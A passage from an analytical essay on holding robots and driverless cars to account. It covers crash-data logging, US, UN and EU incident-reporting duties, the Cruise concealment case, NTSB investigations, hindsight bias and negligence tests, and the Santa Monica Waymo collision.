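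Raw data are also the most intrusive part of the log. A full record from Austin would include video of children getting on a bus at a known time and place. A robot in a private home could record far more, and the draft ethical black box has fields for sound and pictures. The rule for ordinary crash recorders, *UN Regulation No 160* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), avoids the problem by leaving out the vehicle's identity, its location, the date and time, and driver information. Such a record is suitable for studying how well brakes work, but a reviewer of the Austin case could not use it to match the car to the bus.

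A better compromise is to delete most footage quickly and keep only what surrounds events that may need review. A company can also store the footage apart from the hash chain and put only its code in the chain, so that it can erase the pictures of a particular child without breaking the chain. Nian and colleagues also suggest redaction and encryption, but admit that they have not established which of these methods leave the evidence good enough for an audit. A company could also use privacy as an excuse to delete a recording that makes it look bad, so it should need an outside body's permission to erase anything from an event under review.

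The hardest problem is that the company usually holds the data. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, the plaintiffs' expert recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. Codes stored with a regulator would stop a company from rewriting its log, but not from refusing to hand it over or claiming to have lost it. A recording rule therefore needs a deadline for producing the log and a penalty for missing it. The simplest penalty would be for the forum to assume that the missing data would have counted against the company. For example, if Waymo could not produce the picture its agent saw, the forum would assume that the picture was too poor to support a confident "No".

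## Reporting incidents and investigating them

A regulator can ask for a robot's log only if it knows that something happened. In Austin, school bus cameras, not compulsory reports, revealed that Waymo cars were passing the buses. In Atlanta, according to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, reports of the same behaviour depended on people seeing it happen.

### What US companies must report

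The main US rule is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of an order first issued in 2021. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies to the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names in it, 106 as of May 2026. They must report certain crashes on public roads if the driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. Without those 30 seconds, a company could avoid reporting a crash if the software handed control to a person just before the impact.

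For a car with an automated driving system, the deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

- The company has five calendar days if anyone died or went to hospital for treatment, if any vehicle in the crash hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, if an air bag inflated, or if a vehicle needed towing.
- It has until the 15th of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The same deadline applies to cheaper damage if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle in the crash.

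A company does not have to report a crash in which a driver scrapes its parked robotaxi and does $500 of damage. When a crash must be reported, the reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of it, even if it learns from a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report an allegation without waiting to confirm it, and must send an update if it learns something materially new about a serious crash. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

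NHTSA publishes the reports every month. A company may ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and parts of the written narrative. NHTSA can refuse, but outsiders need these three items most to judge the car's decision.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on crashes involving automated driving systems and allows two hours for writing each one. The agency treats these reports as an early warning. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA has used the data to open investigations, including one into General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, but critics find such investigations slow and ad hoc.

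The reports are also the companies' own accounts. Some companies have reported the wrong type of automation, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the data. In May 2026 the agency turned down requests for independent verification because verification would delay the reports and add to the companies' work. NHTSA looks for missing crashes in police reports, news stories and complaints, which is a reasonable way to find them but reveals little about what the software did.

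### The UN and European duties

The UN's new rules for driverless vehicles depend even more on what companies report. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on safety management and on monitoring vehicles in service than on pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers will have to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

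Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, described three levels of reporting in the draft of the parallel global regulation: timely notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. Which occurrences need a short-term report will largely depend on where authorities draw the line between "significant" and routine. The guidance on applying the rules consistently was still a draft in September 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for its possible adoption. UN Regulation No. 185 could take effect two months earlier.

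Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, such as by replacing a robot's software.

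Article 73 covers fewer robots than its wording suggests. The Act leaves vehicles to EU vehicle law, which already requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to report data from use to the approval authorities. For medical devices, including surgical robots, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because separate device rules cover injuries.

The 2024 text also delayed Article 73 until 2 August 2026, and the European Commission has proposed postponing the high-risk rules further, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The 2028 date would apply to most robots.

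| | US Standing General Order | UN Regulation No. 185 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | 16 June 2025 | End of January 2027 at the earliest | 2 August 2026 in the 2024 text; 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the 2025 package |
| **Trigger** | A crash with the system on within the previous 30 seconds | A critical or significant occurrence | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights |
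| **Who reports** | Named manufacturers and operators | Manufacturer | Provider of the AI system |
| **Who receives it** | NHTSA, which publishes a redacted version | Vehicle approval authority | National market surveillance authority |
| **Deadline** | Five days, or the 15th of the next month for lesser crashes | Timely notice, then short-term and periodic reports | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements |
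| **Would it cover the Austin school bus?** | No, because nothing crashed | Only if it counts as a significant occurrence | No, because vehicles fall outside it |

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The best-known failure of crash reporting followed a crash in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing Market Street against the signal, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane, and fled. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath.

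The car then moved again. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and began its usual fallback of pulling over out of traffic. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before stopping again, and she suffered severe injuries. Engineers whom Cruise later hired to examine the data concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

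More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. None of the employees at the meetings mentioned it. They planned to play the video and let officials see for themselves, but a bad internet connection interrupted it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the footage it saw ended at the first stop, but Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and did not receive the full recording until 13 October. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA, under the Standing General Order, also left out the dragging.

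On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. The fines came later and totaled about $2.1 million, which was small for a company that had been losing more than $700 million a quarter. California's utilities regulator, which licenses paid rides, collected $112,500, and NHTSA collected $1.5 million. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 under a deal that deferred prosecution. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a month later.

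Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Even if that is right, Cruise's intentions matter less than they might seem to, because a regulator can't see them and has to decide within days whether the cars should stay on the road. Someone at Cruise needed a strong enough reason to disclose the fact that everyone in the room most wanted to avoid.

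To see how strong that reason must be, suppose that an honest report would cost a company $10 million because the regulator would suspend its cars for a few weeks. If the company hides the facts and is caught, it loses the same $10 million and also pays a penalty. For honesty to be cheaper on average, the penalty has to exceed $10 million if the chance of discovery is one in two, and $90 million if it is one in ten. At the Standing General Order's maximum daily rate, the penalty for a single violation would take almost a year to reach $10 million.

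The suspension and the loss of trust hurt Cruise far more than the fines, and other companies have presumably noticed. But nobody can say how much of that damage came from Cruise's silence about the dragging and how much from the dragging itself, which would have been alarming even if Cruise had described it promptly. A regulator can also encourage honest reporting by reducing the punishment for companies that report frankly. Grounding a fleet after every frank report would discourage future ones, but the regulator should still be able to ground dangerous cars as a precaution, even when the company has been honest.

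A drawback of heavy penalties for omissions is that a company that fears them may let its lawyers write every report. The order lets a company file what it knows and correct it later, which leaves some room for honest mistakes. Cruise wouldn't have needed that room, because its staff already knew. When NHTSA amended the order in 2025, it also dropped the one-day reports required for the most serious crashes, so a company in Cruise's position now has five days. The extra time should produce more complete reports, but it leaves a car with the same fault on the road for longer before the regulator has anything in writing.

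### How the NTSB investigates

NHTSA looks for defects and can force a recall. The NTSB investigates why an incident happened and how to prevent another, but it cannot force a recall. As Koopman describes the process, the NTSB publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days, with initial facts and no conclusions. The final report usually takes 12 to 24 months and follows a meeting of the board. For the Austin school bus case, the final report would come between early 2027 and early 2028, by which time Waymo will probably have replaced the car's software many times.

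The NTSB relies on engineers from the companies it investigates to help collect and interpret evidence. It makes organisations with useful technical knowledge, such as the manufacturer and the operator, parties to the investigation. This reliance is hard to avoid when only the company knows how to read its own data. The NTSB does the analysis and determines probable cause itself, although parties may submit proposed conclusions. It does not admit lawyers or insurers as parties, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

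Parties to an NTSB investigation get early access to its findings and, in return, agree not to release information about it without permission. Tesla released information without permission in 2018, after a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in blog posts that pointed to the driver's inattention. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party, though Tesla said it had chosen to leave. Being a party gives a company an advantage, because it learns what investigators have found long before an injured person does. Taking away that access is one of the few sanctions the NTSB has.

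The NTSB's recommendations are not binding. It addresses each one to a specific recipient, such as a manufacturer, a city or a regulator, and publicly rates the response. Koopman lists six recommendations, dating back to 2015, for which the NTSB had rated the responses of NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable by 2021. Two of the six came from the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The NTSB asked that NHTSA require companies testing driverless cars on public roads to submit assessments of their own safety, and that NHTSA evaluate those assessments. NHTSA did not impose this modest requirement.

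The NTSB also takes few cases. Its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists only two completed investigations of vehicles that were driving themselves at the time of a crash: Tempe, and a slow shuttle's collision in Las Vegas in 2017. Two more were open in April 2026, one into the Austin school bus incident and the other into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica. The NTSB also investigated Ford's hands-free system, but that counts as driver assistance. Koopman argues that thorough inquiries into a few events can teach the whole industry something. But they can't be the usual way to review thousands of crashes a year.

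### Investigators on the public payroll, and companies that investigate themselves

Britain has legislated for permanent investigators before driverless cars are common there. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. Their job is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises, take evidence and require people to answer questions, and obstructing them is a crime. The government plans to bring the Act fully into operation in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors are still untested.

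The Act deals with concealment separately. A company commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false information, the penalty is heavier in cases of death or serious injury, and managers can be personally liable. This is a better division than the American one, because an engineer can speak to an inspector whose job is not to assign blame, while the criminal law enforces the company's duty to tell the truth. One weakness is that the same minister appoints the inspectors and authorises the vehicles, and might not welcome a finding that the authorisation was a mistake.

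Most investigation will still happen inside companies, as it does in other industries. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) notes that airlines and hospitals carry out hundreds or thousands of inquiries a year into minor incidents and near misses, often within days. Many have a safety team that is separate from operations and whose findings are not used in disciplinary proceedings. An internal team knows the equipment and can work quickly. Quinn Emanuel's report on Cruise shows that a company can even commission a harsh account of itself, though Cruise did so after California had suspended its permits and published the report when the company had little left to protect.

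An operator's own inquiry is a problem when it is the only one. In 2026, a US strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. People made the strike decision with AI support, and the Pentagon investigated its own conduct. *Newsweek* reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

An accident involving a robot in a private home may never be investigated. Winfield and colleagues imagine a care robot that fails to call for help when an elderly woman falls, and is wandering aimlessly when the paramedics arrive. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn why, and the manufacturer might not have the tools to find out. Winfield and colleagues propose investigating such accidents as rigorously as air crashes, to establish what happened, why, and what should change, but they don't specify who would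 investigate.

### What nobody has to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not near misses. If a driverless car stops inches from a child, the company does not have to report it, even though only luck may have prevented a crash. In 2026, several groups asked NHTSA to require reports of near misses. The agency declined because the reports would add to companies' burden and it wanted to concentrate on the kinds of event that had most informed its investigations.

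Reporting near misses would be a substantial burden if people had to write every report. Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week in early 2026. If they braked sharply to avoid something once every 1,000 miles, a hypothetical rate, they would produce about 4,000 near misses a week. At NHTSA's allowance of two hours per report, writing the reports would occupy about 200 people full-time. But a car that already logs its braking could send a short record automatically, and people would need to write only about the worst cases. NHTSA's argument is therefore a weak reason to reject collecting near misses altogether, though it is a good reason not to extend the present form to them.

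The order also doesn't require a report when a car breaks a rule without hitting anything. The Austin school district had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, and none needed a crash report unless something had been hit or damaged. In July 2026, NHTSA complained that driverless vehicles were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and gave companies until the end of the month to offer solutions, as Popa (2026) reported in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. Delaying an ambulance can kill somebody, but the order doesn't require a report if the car only blocks the way, because that isn't a crash.

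California has filled part of this gap. Since July 2026, police there have been able to give a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, but only if an officer sees the violation. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV.

It is fair to expect driverless car companies to report their cars' harmless violations, even though people never report their own. A company's report may reveal a fault in every car it runs, and the company already has the recording. School Bus Fleet cites a survey that put illegal passes of school buses in the United States at about 39.3 million a year, nearly all of them presumably by human drivers, but a driver who reported one would improve only that driver's behaviour, at best.

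Remote assistance is the hardest of these gaps to see from outside, because the companies in Senator Markey's 2026 inquiry would not disclose how often they used it. He also asked where the remote staff worked, what qualifications they had and how the companies protected the connection from attack. Waymo was the only company using staff overseas, and a substantial share of its remote workers had no US driving licence. Each company had set its own limit for how much delay was dangerous. Markey urged NHTSA to investigate further and said he was working on legislation.

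Crash reports sometimes mention a remote driver. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla filing that classified a crash as a remote operator collision. Remote advice is easier to miss, because the software is still driving when it receives a wrong answer. Consumer Reports has asked NHTSA to require every report to state whether the car had remote assistance or remote operation, whether it had left its intended conditions, and whether it had begun a fallback stop. Such a rule would have made Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre an explicit item on the form, harder to leave out than a sentence in a narrative, but would still have missed the false "No" in Austin.

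### Injuries in hospitals and factories

Incident records for robots off the road go back further but are of lower quality. Winfield and colleagues cite a study of 10,624 reports on robotic surgery that the US Food and Drug Administration collected between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 8,061 device malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths over more than 1.75 million operations, or about 80 reported injuries and eight reported deaths per 100,000 operations.

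Neither rate measures how dangerous the robots were. A report of a death doesn't establish that the robot caused it, and some of these patients were gravely ill. Many injuries also never reach the database. In 2012, hospitals reported about 14% of harm to their own incident systems. If the same share applied here, the true number of injuries would be roughly seven times the reported number, but nobody knows whether it does. The surgical robots of those years also copied a surgeon's hand movements and made few choices of their own, so the figures are better evidence about reporting than about machine judgment.

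Counts of robot-related workplace deaths differ. Winfield and colleagues searched the US workplace safety regulator's accident records for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents since 1984, 29 of them fatal. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research body, had counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne (2023), a researcher at the same institute, later found only 41 in a national census of fatal injuries, though the search covered a slightly longer period, 1992 to 2017. Whether a death is counted depends on what the investigator called the machine and which words the researcher searched for. With official counts of deaths this inconsistent, there is little hope of accurately counting sprains and near misses.

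The better workplace studies show how accidents happen as well as how many there are. One from Finland, which Winfield and colleagues also describe, examined 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006. Only about 20% happened while the machine was running normally. Many happened when a worker went in to fix a fault and the robot moved unexpectedly. Investigators who looked only at the robot's software would overlook a missing guard and the worker's reason for reaching inside.

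No comparable database covers robots that operate among the public. Winfield and colleagues knew of one accident, in which a shopping-mall security robot bruised a child's leg, only because a newspaper had covered it.

### Confidential or public

Public reports let people outside the regulator check a company's account. A city can compare a crash report with what its firefighters saw, and a rival can look for the same fault in its own cars. In a January 2026 survey by Consumer Reports, 89% of Americans thought that companies should have to tell regulators about collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety, but the question did not cover how much the public should see.

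The usual argument for secrecy is that companies would share more if competitors and lawyers couldn't read their reports. This is plausible for near misses, which no US company now has to report, but much less persuasive for crashes, which companies must report by law. Secrecy also makes it less likely that somebody will notice what a report leaves out, because fewer people can see it. After the Cruise crash, the DMV found out about the dragging only because another agency had the information and passed it on.

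Individuals need confidentiality more than companies do. A remote agent may know that the pictures arrive blurred every evening, and a nurse may know that a delivery robot regularly cuts across the path of hospital beds. Neither fact would appear in a crash report. These people also risk being blamed for faults that were mostly someone else's. Winfield and colleagues call this position a moral crumple zone, a term borrowed from research on automation. NASA's reporting system for pilots is an obvious model, since NASA receives the reports but can't punish anyone.

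NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots would be hard to copy for the remote agents who assist robotaxis. NASA can hide a pilot among many thousands by removing the name and a few details. Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at a time, and its logs record who answered each question. If a published report described a blurred picture of a school bus on a particular morning, the company could identify the agent who wrote it in minutes. The body receiving the reports would have to combine similar ones, publish them months later and leave out the place and time. The law would also have to forbid retaliation, because the company could still easily guess who wrote some of them.

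The two kinds of reporting can therefore work side by side. Companies should report crashes and serious rule-breaking publicly, under penalties large enough to deter them from staying silent. They could report near misses to the regulator in confidence, provided that it publishes the totals. People who work with the robots should be able to report in confidence to someone other than the company or the regulator, and their reports should not replace the company's own.

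## Judging one decision by what was known at the time

A forum reviewing a robot's decision usually knows the outcome, which was not available to the robot when it acted. The Waymo car that drove past a loading school bus in Austin hit nobody. If a child had run out, the decision would have been the same, but the forum would almost certainly have judged it more severely. Good decisions can also end badly, so a fair review has to reconstruct the information the robot had, or should have had, before the outcome.

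### What knowing the result does to a judgment

Judging a decision only by what was known at the time is harder than it sounds. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who were told that the British had won put it at 57%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the result to answer as if they didn't, and knowing it still raised their estimates. This effect is called hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more predictable than it was because one knows that it happened.

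Outcome bias is rating the same decision as worse because its result was bad. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988, in five studies with students. In one case, a doctor operated on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The students knew this rate too, so they learned nothing new about the odds from the result. They still rated the decision as better when the patient lived than when he died, even though the students Baron and Hershey asked felt that results should not count.

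*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 2,058 Americans. Participants rated the decision to operate on a scale from −3 to 3, and the mean was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. When the same people rated the same cases again about a month later, the means were 1.64 and 1.04. In this version, the successful operation had an 8% chance of death and the failed one had a 2% chance. Anyone judging by the odds alone would have rated the decision higher in the case where the patient died, so the gap probably understates the bias.

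Toubia and colleagues also had a language model imitate each participant, and its ratings did not vary significantly with the outcome. A language model might therefore be useful as a second reader in a review. But all the imitations were favorable to the doctor, so the similar ratings may only reflect a bias in favor of medicine.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects findings of negligence in 1995. They asked one group whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood that might never come, and 24% thought it should. A second group saw parallel evidence presented as a trial after a flood, and 57% found the city negligent for not having paid. A third group got instructions designed to counter hindsight, but the instructions made no significant difference. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on human and automated judgment in courts, lists several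 experiments that found hindsight bias in jurors and professional judges.

*Moral judgment as information processing* points out that a consequentialist would call a judge biased for ignoring results rather than for using them, since in their view consequences are all that ultimately matters. That is a fair point about what to call bias, but it doesn't help a forum decide what a robot should do next time, when nobody will know the result in advance.

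A better reason to look at results is that they are evidence about the odds. Suppose a company estimates that its cars will hit something on one in 10,000 drives past a queue. A regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that this estimate is right and a 10% chance that the true figure is one in 100. If a car hits something on its first drive, the regulator should raise the chance that the estimate was wrong from 10% to about 92%. Whether the company was careless to believe its estimate still depends on the evidence it had before the collision.

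### Whether people judge machines more by results

Outcome bias may affect judgments of robots more than judgments of people. *How Humans Judge Machines* reports experiments in which more than 6,000 Americans reacted to scenarios such as a car accident, with half reading only about human actions and half only about machine actions. Participants judged machines mainly by perceived harm, but judged people by both harm and intention. The effect is clearest in accidents, according to Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, because observers give a person, but not a machine, some credit for meaning no harm.

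*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes the same pattern across more than 80 randomised experiments. It also cites an earlier study of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever sacrifices a few people to save many. Participants expected a robot to pull the lever, and were more forgiving of a human who didn't.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports quite different results from three studies with 1,153 people. Participants blamed an AI system's designers and users more when its decisions were more harmful, but the degree of harm had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system itself. That depended instead on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. These results contradict the simple version of the claim, although the studies were not a direct replication of the earlier experiments because Lima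 and colleagues asked specifically about blame.

Other research is just as divided. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* notes that studies have reached no consistent conclusion, and *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites work in which people blamed humans more than AI for the same harmful act. The disagreement about the machine may matter little to a forum. If greater harm leads people to blame designers and users more, outcome bias will still affect the company that has to answer for the robot.

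### The cost of being careful

To avoid judging a decision by its result, a forum needs a test that uses only what someone could have known beforehand. One of the best-known comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 US appeals court decision. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, drifted into a tanker and sunk. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the resulting harm (L) and the burden of precautions (B). The owner was careless if B was less than P times L.

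Take an invented car that drives past a queue of stopped vehicles. The queue hides the pavement, and three things can happen.

| What happens | Probability | Would slower driving have avoided contact? | Responsibility of the car's speed for contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No child appears | 0.97 | There is no contact to avoid | 0 |
| A child appears, and the car could have avoided her | 0.02 | Yes | 1 |
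| A child appears, and nothing would have helped | 0.01 | No | 0 |

Slowing down prevents contact only in the second row, so its benefit is 0.02 times the harm. A reviewer who used the whole 0.03 chance of contact would overstate the benefit. If hitting a child has a loss of 1,000 and slowing down for a few seconds has a loss of 1, slowing down avoids an expected loss of 20 and adds a loss of 1. The car should therefore slow down, and failing to do so is careless even on the 97 drives in 100 when no child appears.

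Using the Hand formula means putting a price on an injured child, which many people dislike, and a company that set the price low enough could excuse almost anything. In this example, though, driving on would make sense only if the loss were below 50, so people are more likely to dispute the probability of 0.02.

### Blame as expected responsibility

The last column of the table measures how far a result depended on one action, using a definition from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*. An action that helped cause a result has a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before changing that action alone would change the result. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. After an 11–0 win, five others would have to switch sides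 first, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

The same arithmetic applies to remote assistance. Suppose two remote agents wrongly clear a car to pass a school bus that is loading. If the car needed only one approval, each agent has a responsibility of 1/2. If it needed both, each has a responsibility of 1, because either could have stopped the car. Responsibilities don't have to add up to 1, so they shouldn't be read as shares of a total.

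Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility, which depends on what actually happened, from blame, which is the responsibility someone should have expected to bear given what they believed before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. All ten have a blame of 1/10, because as far as they knew, each had a one-in-ten chance of firing the live bullets.

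For the car passing the queue, blame is 0.97 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 0, or 0.02. If the situation in the second row of the table then occurs, the responsibility of the car's speed is 1. Both figures are correct, but a reviewer who uses the responsibility figure of 1 to judge the decision makes the same mistake as Baron and Hershey's students.

A reviewer who knows after the event that the car hit a child, but not whether slower driving would have helped, can rule out the first row. This raises the expected responsibility to 0.02 divided by 0.03, or about 0.67. That figure is a correct estimate of what the speed probably did and is useful for deciding what to change. It is unfair only as a measure of what the car should have expected. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used the beliefs a person had before acting, those they should have had, and those they had afterwards.

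Blame on this definition takes no account of severity. It would still be 0.02 if the queue hid a cardboard box that the wind might blow into the road. Multiplying blame by the loss accounts for severity. If the loss is 1,000 for the child and 10 for the box, the results are 20 and 0.2, so slowing down, with a burden of 1, is worthwhile only for the child. This product is the right-hand side of the Hand formula. The formula also includes the alternatives open to the driver and their burdens, which Chockler and Halpern also deliberately left out.

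Severity can also change what counts as a cause. In the third row of the table, the car would have hit the child at any speed. But a car at 17 miles per hour has nearly three times the energy of the same car at 10, so at the lower speed the child might have had a bruise instead of a broken leg. If the forum asks what caused a serious injury, instead of what caused the contact, speed could be a cause in the third row too, and blame would rise from 0.02 to as much as 0.03.

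### Beliefs the robot should not have held

A robot that underestimates a danger looks blameless if the forum accepts the robot's own estimate. Suppose the car's software had estimated the chance of the second row at 0.0001, perhaps because its training data included few school mornings. Blame would fall to 0.0001 and the expected loss to 0.1, less than the loss from slowing down. Driving on would then count as reasonable, so a company could make its cars look more careful by training them on less data about children.

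Chockler and Halpern illustrate the same difficulty with a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill patients with high blood pressure. If a patient dies, the doctor's blame is zero when judged by what the doctor actually believed. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the danger, which is well documented in the medical literature, and taken the patient's blood pressure. The blame is high when judged by what the doctor would have believed after doing so.

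For a robot, a forum can make this comparison quite precisely if the log records the software's estimate. It can check that estimate against what would be supported by the evidence available that morning, such as maps of schools, their opening times and recordings from the rest of the fleet. If the two agree and the car still drove too fast, the fault is in how it chose its action. If the car acted sensibly on an absurd estimate, the forum should ask the company where the estimate came from.

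The phrase "should have known" still allows hindsight to influence the judgment, because the forum decides after the accident what the robot should have known. *Graham v. Connor* requires US judges to take the view of a reasonable officer on the scene, but the results from Kamin and Rachlinski's third group suggest that instructions alone do little to reduce hindsight bias. Keeping the outcome from the people who judge the decision would be more reliable. The forum could stop the recording just before the child appears, mix it with recordings of drives that ended without incident, and ask drivers or safety engineers how fast the car should be going. This can't work for a case that everyone has seen on the news, but it would suit the many cases that don't make the news.

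### The collision in Santa Monica

A real case similar to the invented one happened at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and, now empty, turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went around the front of it and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large Chevrolet Suburban.

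The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked and struck her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The car was in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The weather was clear and the road was dry. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this preliminary account in March.

Waymo defended the car by comparing it to a reference driver, a model of a competent, attentive human in the same situation. The company said that its car had slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that an attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14. If that is right, the human's car would have hit her with more than five times the energy.

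The comparison covers what happened after the girl came into view. It assumes that the human driver was also travelling at 17 miles per hour, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly. That driver would have seen a school and a queue of cars at drop-off time, with the pavement hidden behind them. The court that ruled against the helicopter pilot William Chritton would have started there too, by asking whether the emergency could have been foreseen and avoided.

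Waymo reported that its car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting the girl. Braking equally hard over the same distance always reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, in this case 289 − 36, or 253. The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so if the car had started braking at the same distance from her, it would have stopped in time from any speed up to about 16 miles per hour. It would not have hit her at 15, the speed limit that had ended 40 feet earlier. This rough estimate assumes that the braking was constant and Waymo's speeds are accurate, so a proper reconstruction could give a somewhat different threshold.

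Slowing down would also have delayed the car very little. A queue of five vehicles is perhaps 30 metres long, and passing it at 12 miles per hour instead of 17 takes less than two extra seconds. Even if slowing down prevented an injury only once in 10,000 such drives, each injury avoided would require about four and a half hours of extra driving time, in this case by a car with no passengers.

On the evidence so far, the car braked very well but probably approached too fast, and that judgment should be the same whether the girl walked away or died. The school, the hour and the queue were all there before she was, so criticising the approach doesn't depend on hindsight. In Waymo's favour, the car was well below the posted limit, and a reviewer who knows about the girl will find her easier to predict than she was. Crawling past every parked vehicle would also delay the traffic behind and might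 provoke dangerous overtaking.

The two sides also disagree about where the event starts. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, observes that a causal analysis can identify only the causes included in its model. A model that leaves out smoking can't show that smoking causes lung cancer. Likewise, a model of the Santa Monica collision that begins when the girl appears, with the speed already fixed, can't show that the speed was a cause.

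### The competent and careful human driver

The same disagreement appears in the new international rules. Connected Automated Driving reports that UN Regulation No. 185 requires a driverless vehicle to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". UN News adds that manufacturers must show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and that their testing tools, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility standards.

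A careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver. Statistics on human crashes include people who were drunk, texting or half asleep, so a car could do better than the human average and still drive worse than a careful person. There is no such careful person to measure, so the manufacturer has to construct a model of one.

One way to judge a decision is to compare it with that of a reference driver, modelled from reaction times and braking strength. The UN's older rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, includes such a model for situations such as another car cutting in. The model driver needs 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 to start braking. At 17 miles per hour, that driver would travel nearly nine metres before the brakes came on. Models like this are easy to apply and produce the same result every time, but the modelled driver typically either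 does nothing or brakes hard once the danger is visible. The models leave out what careful drivers do earlier, such as slowing down beside a school.

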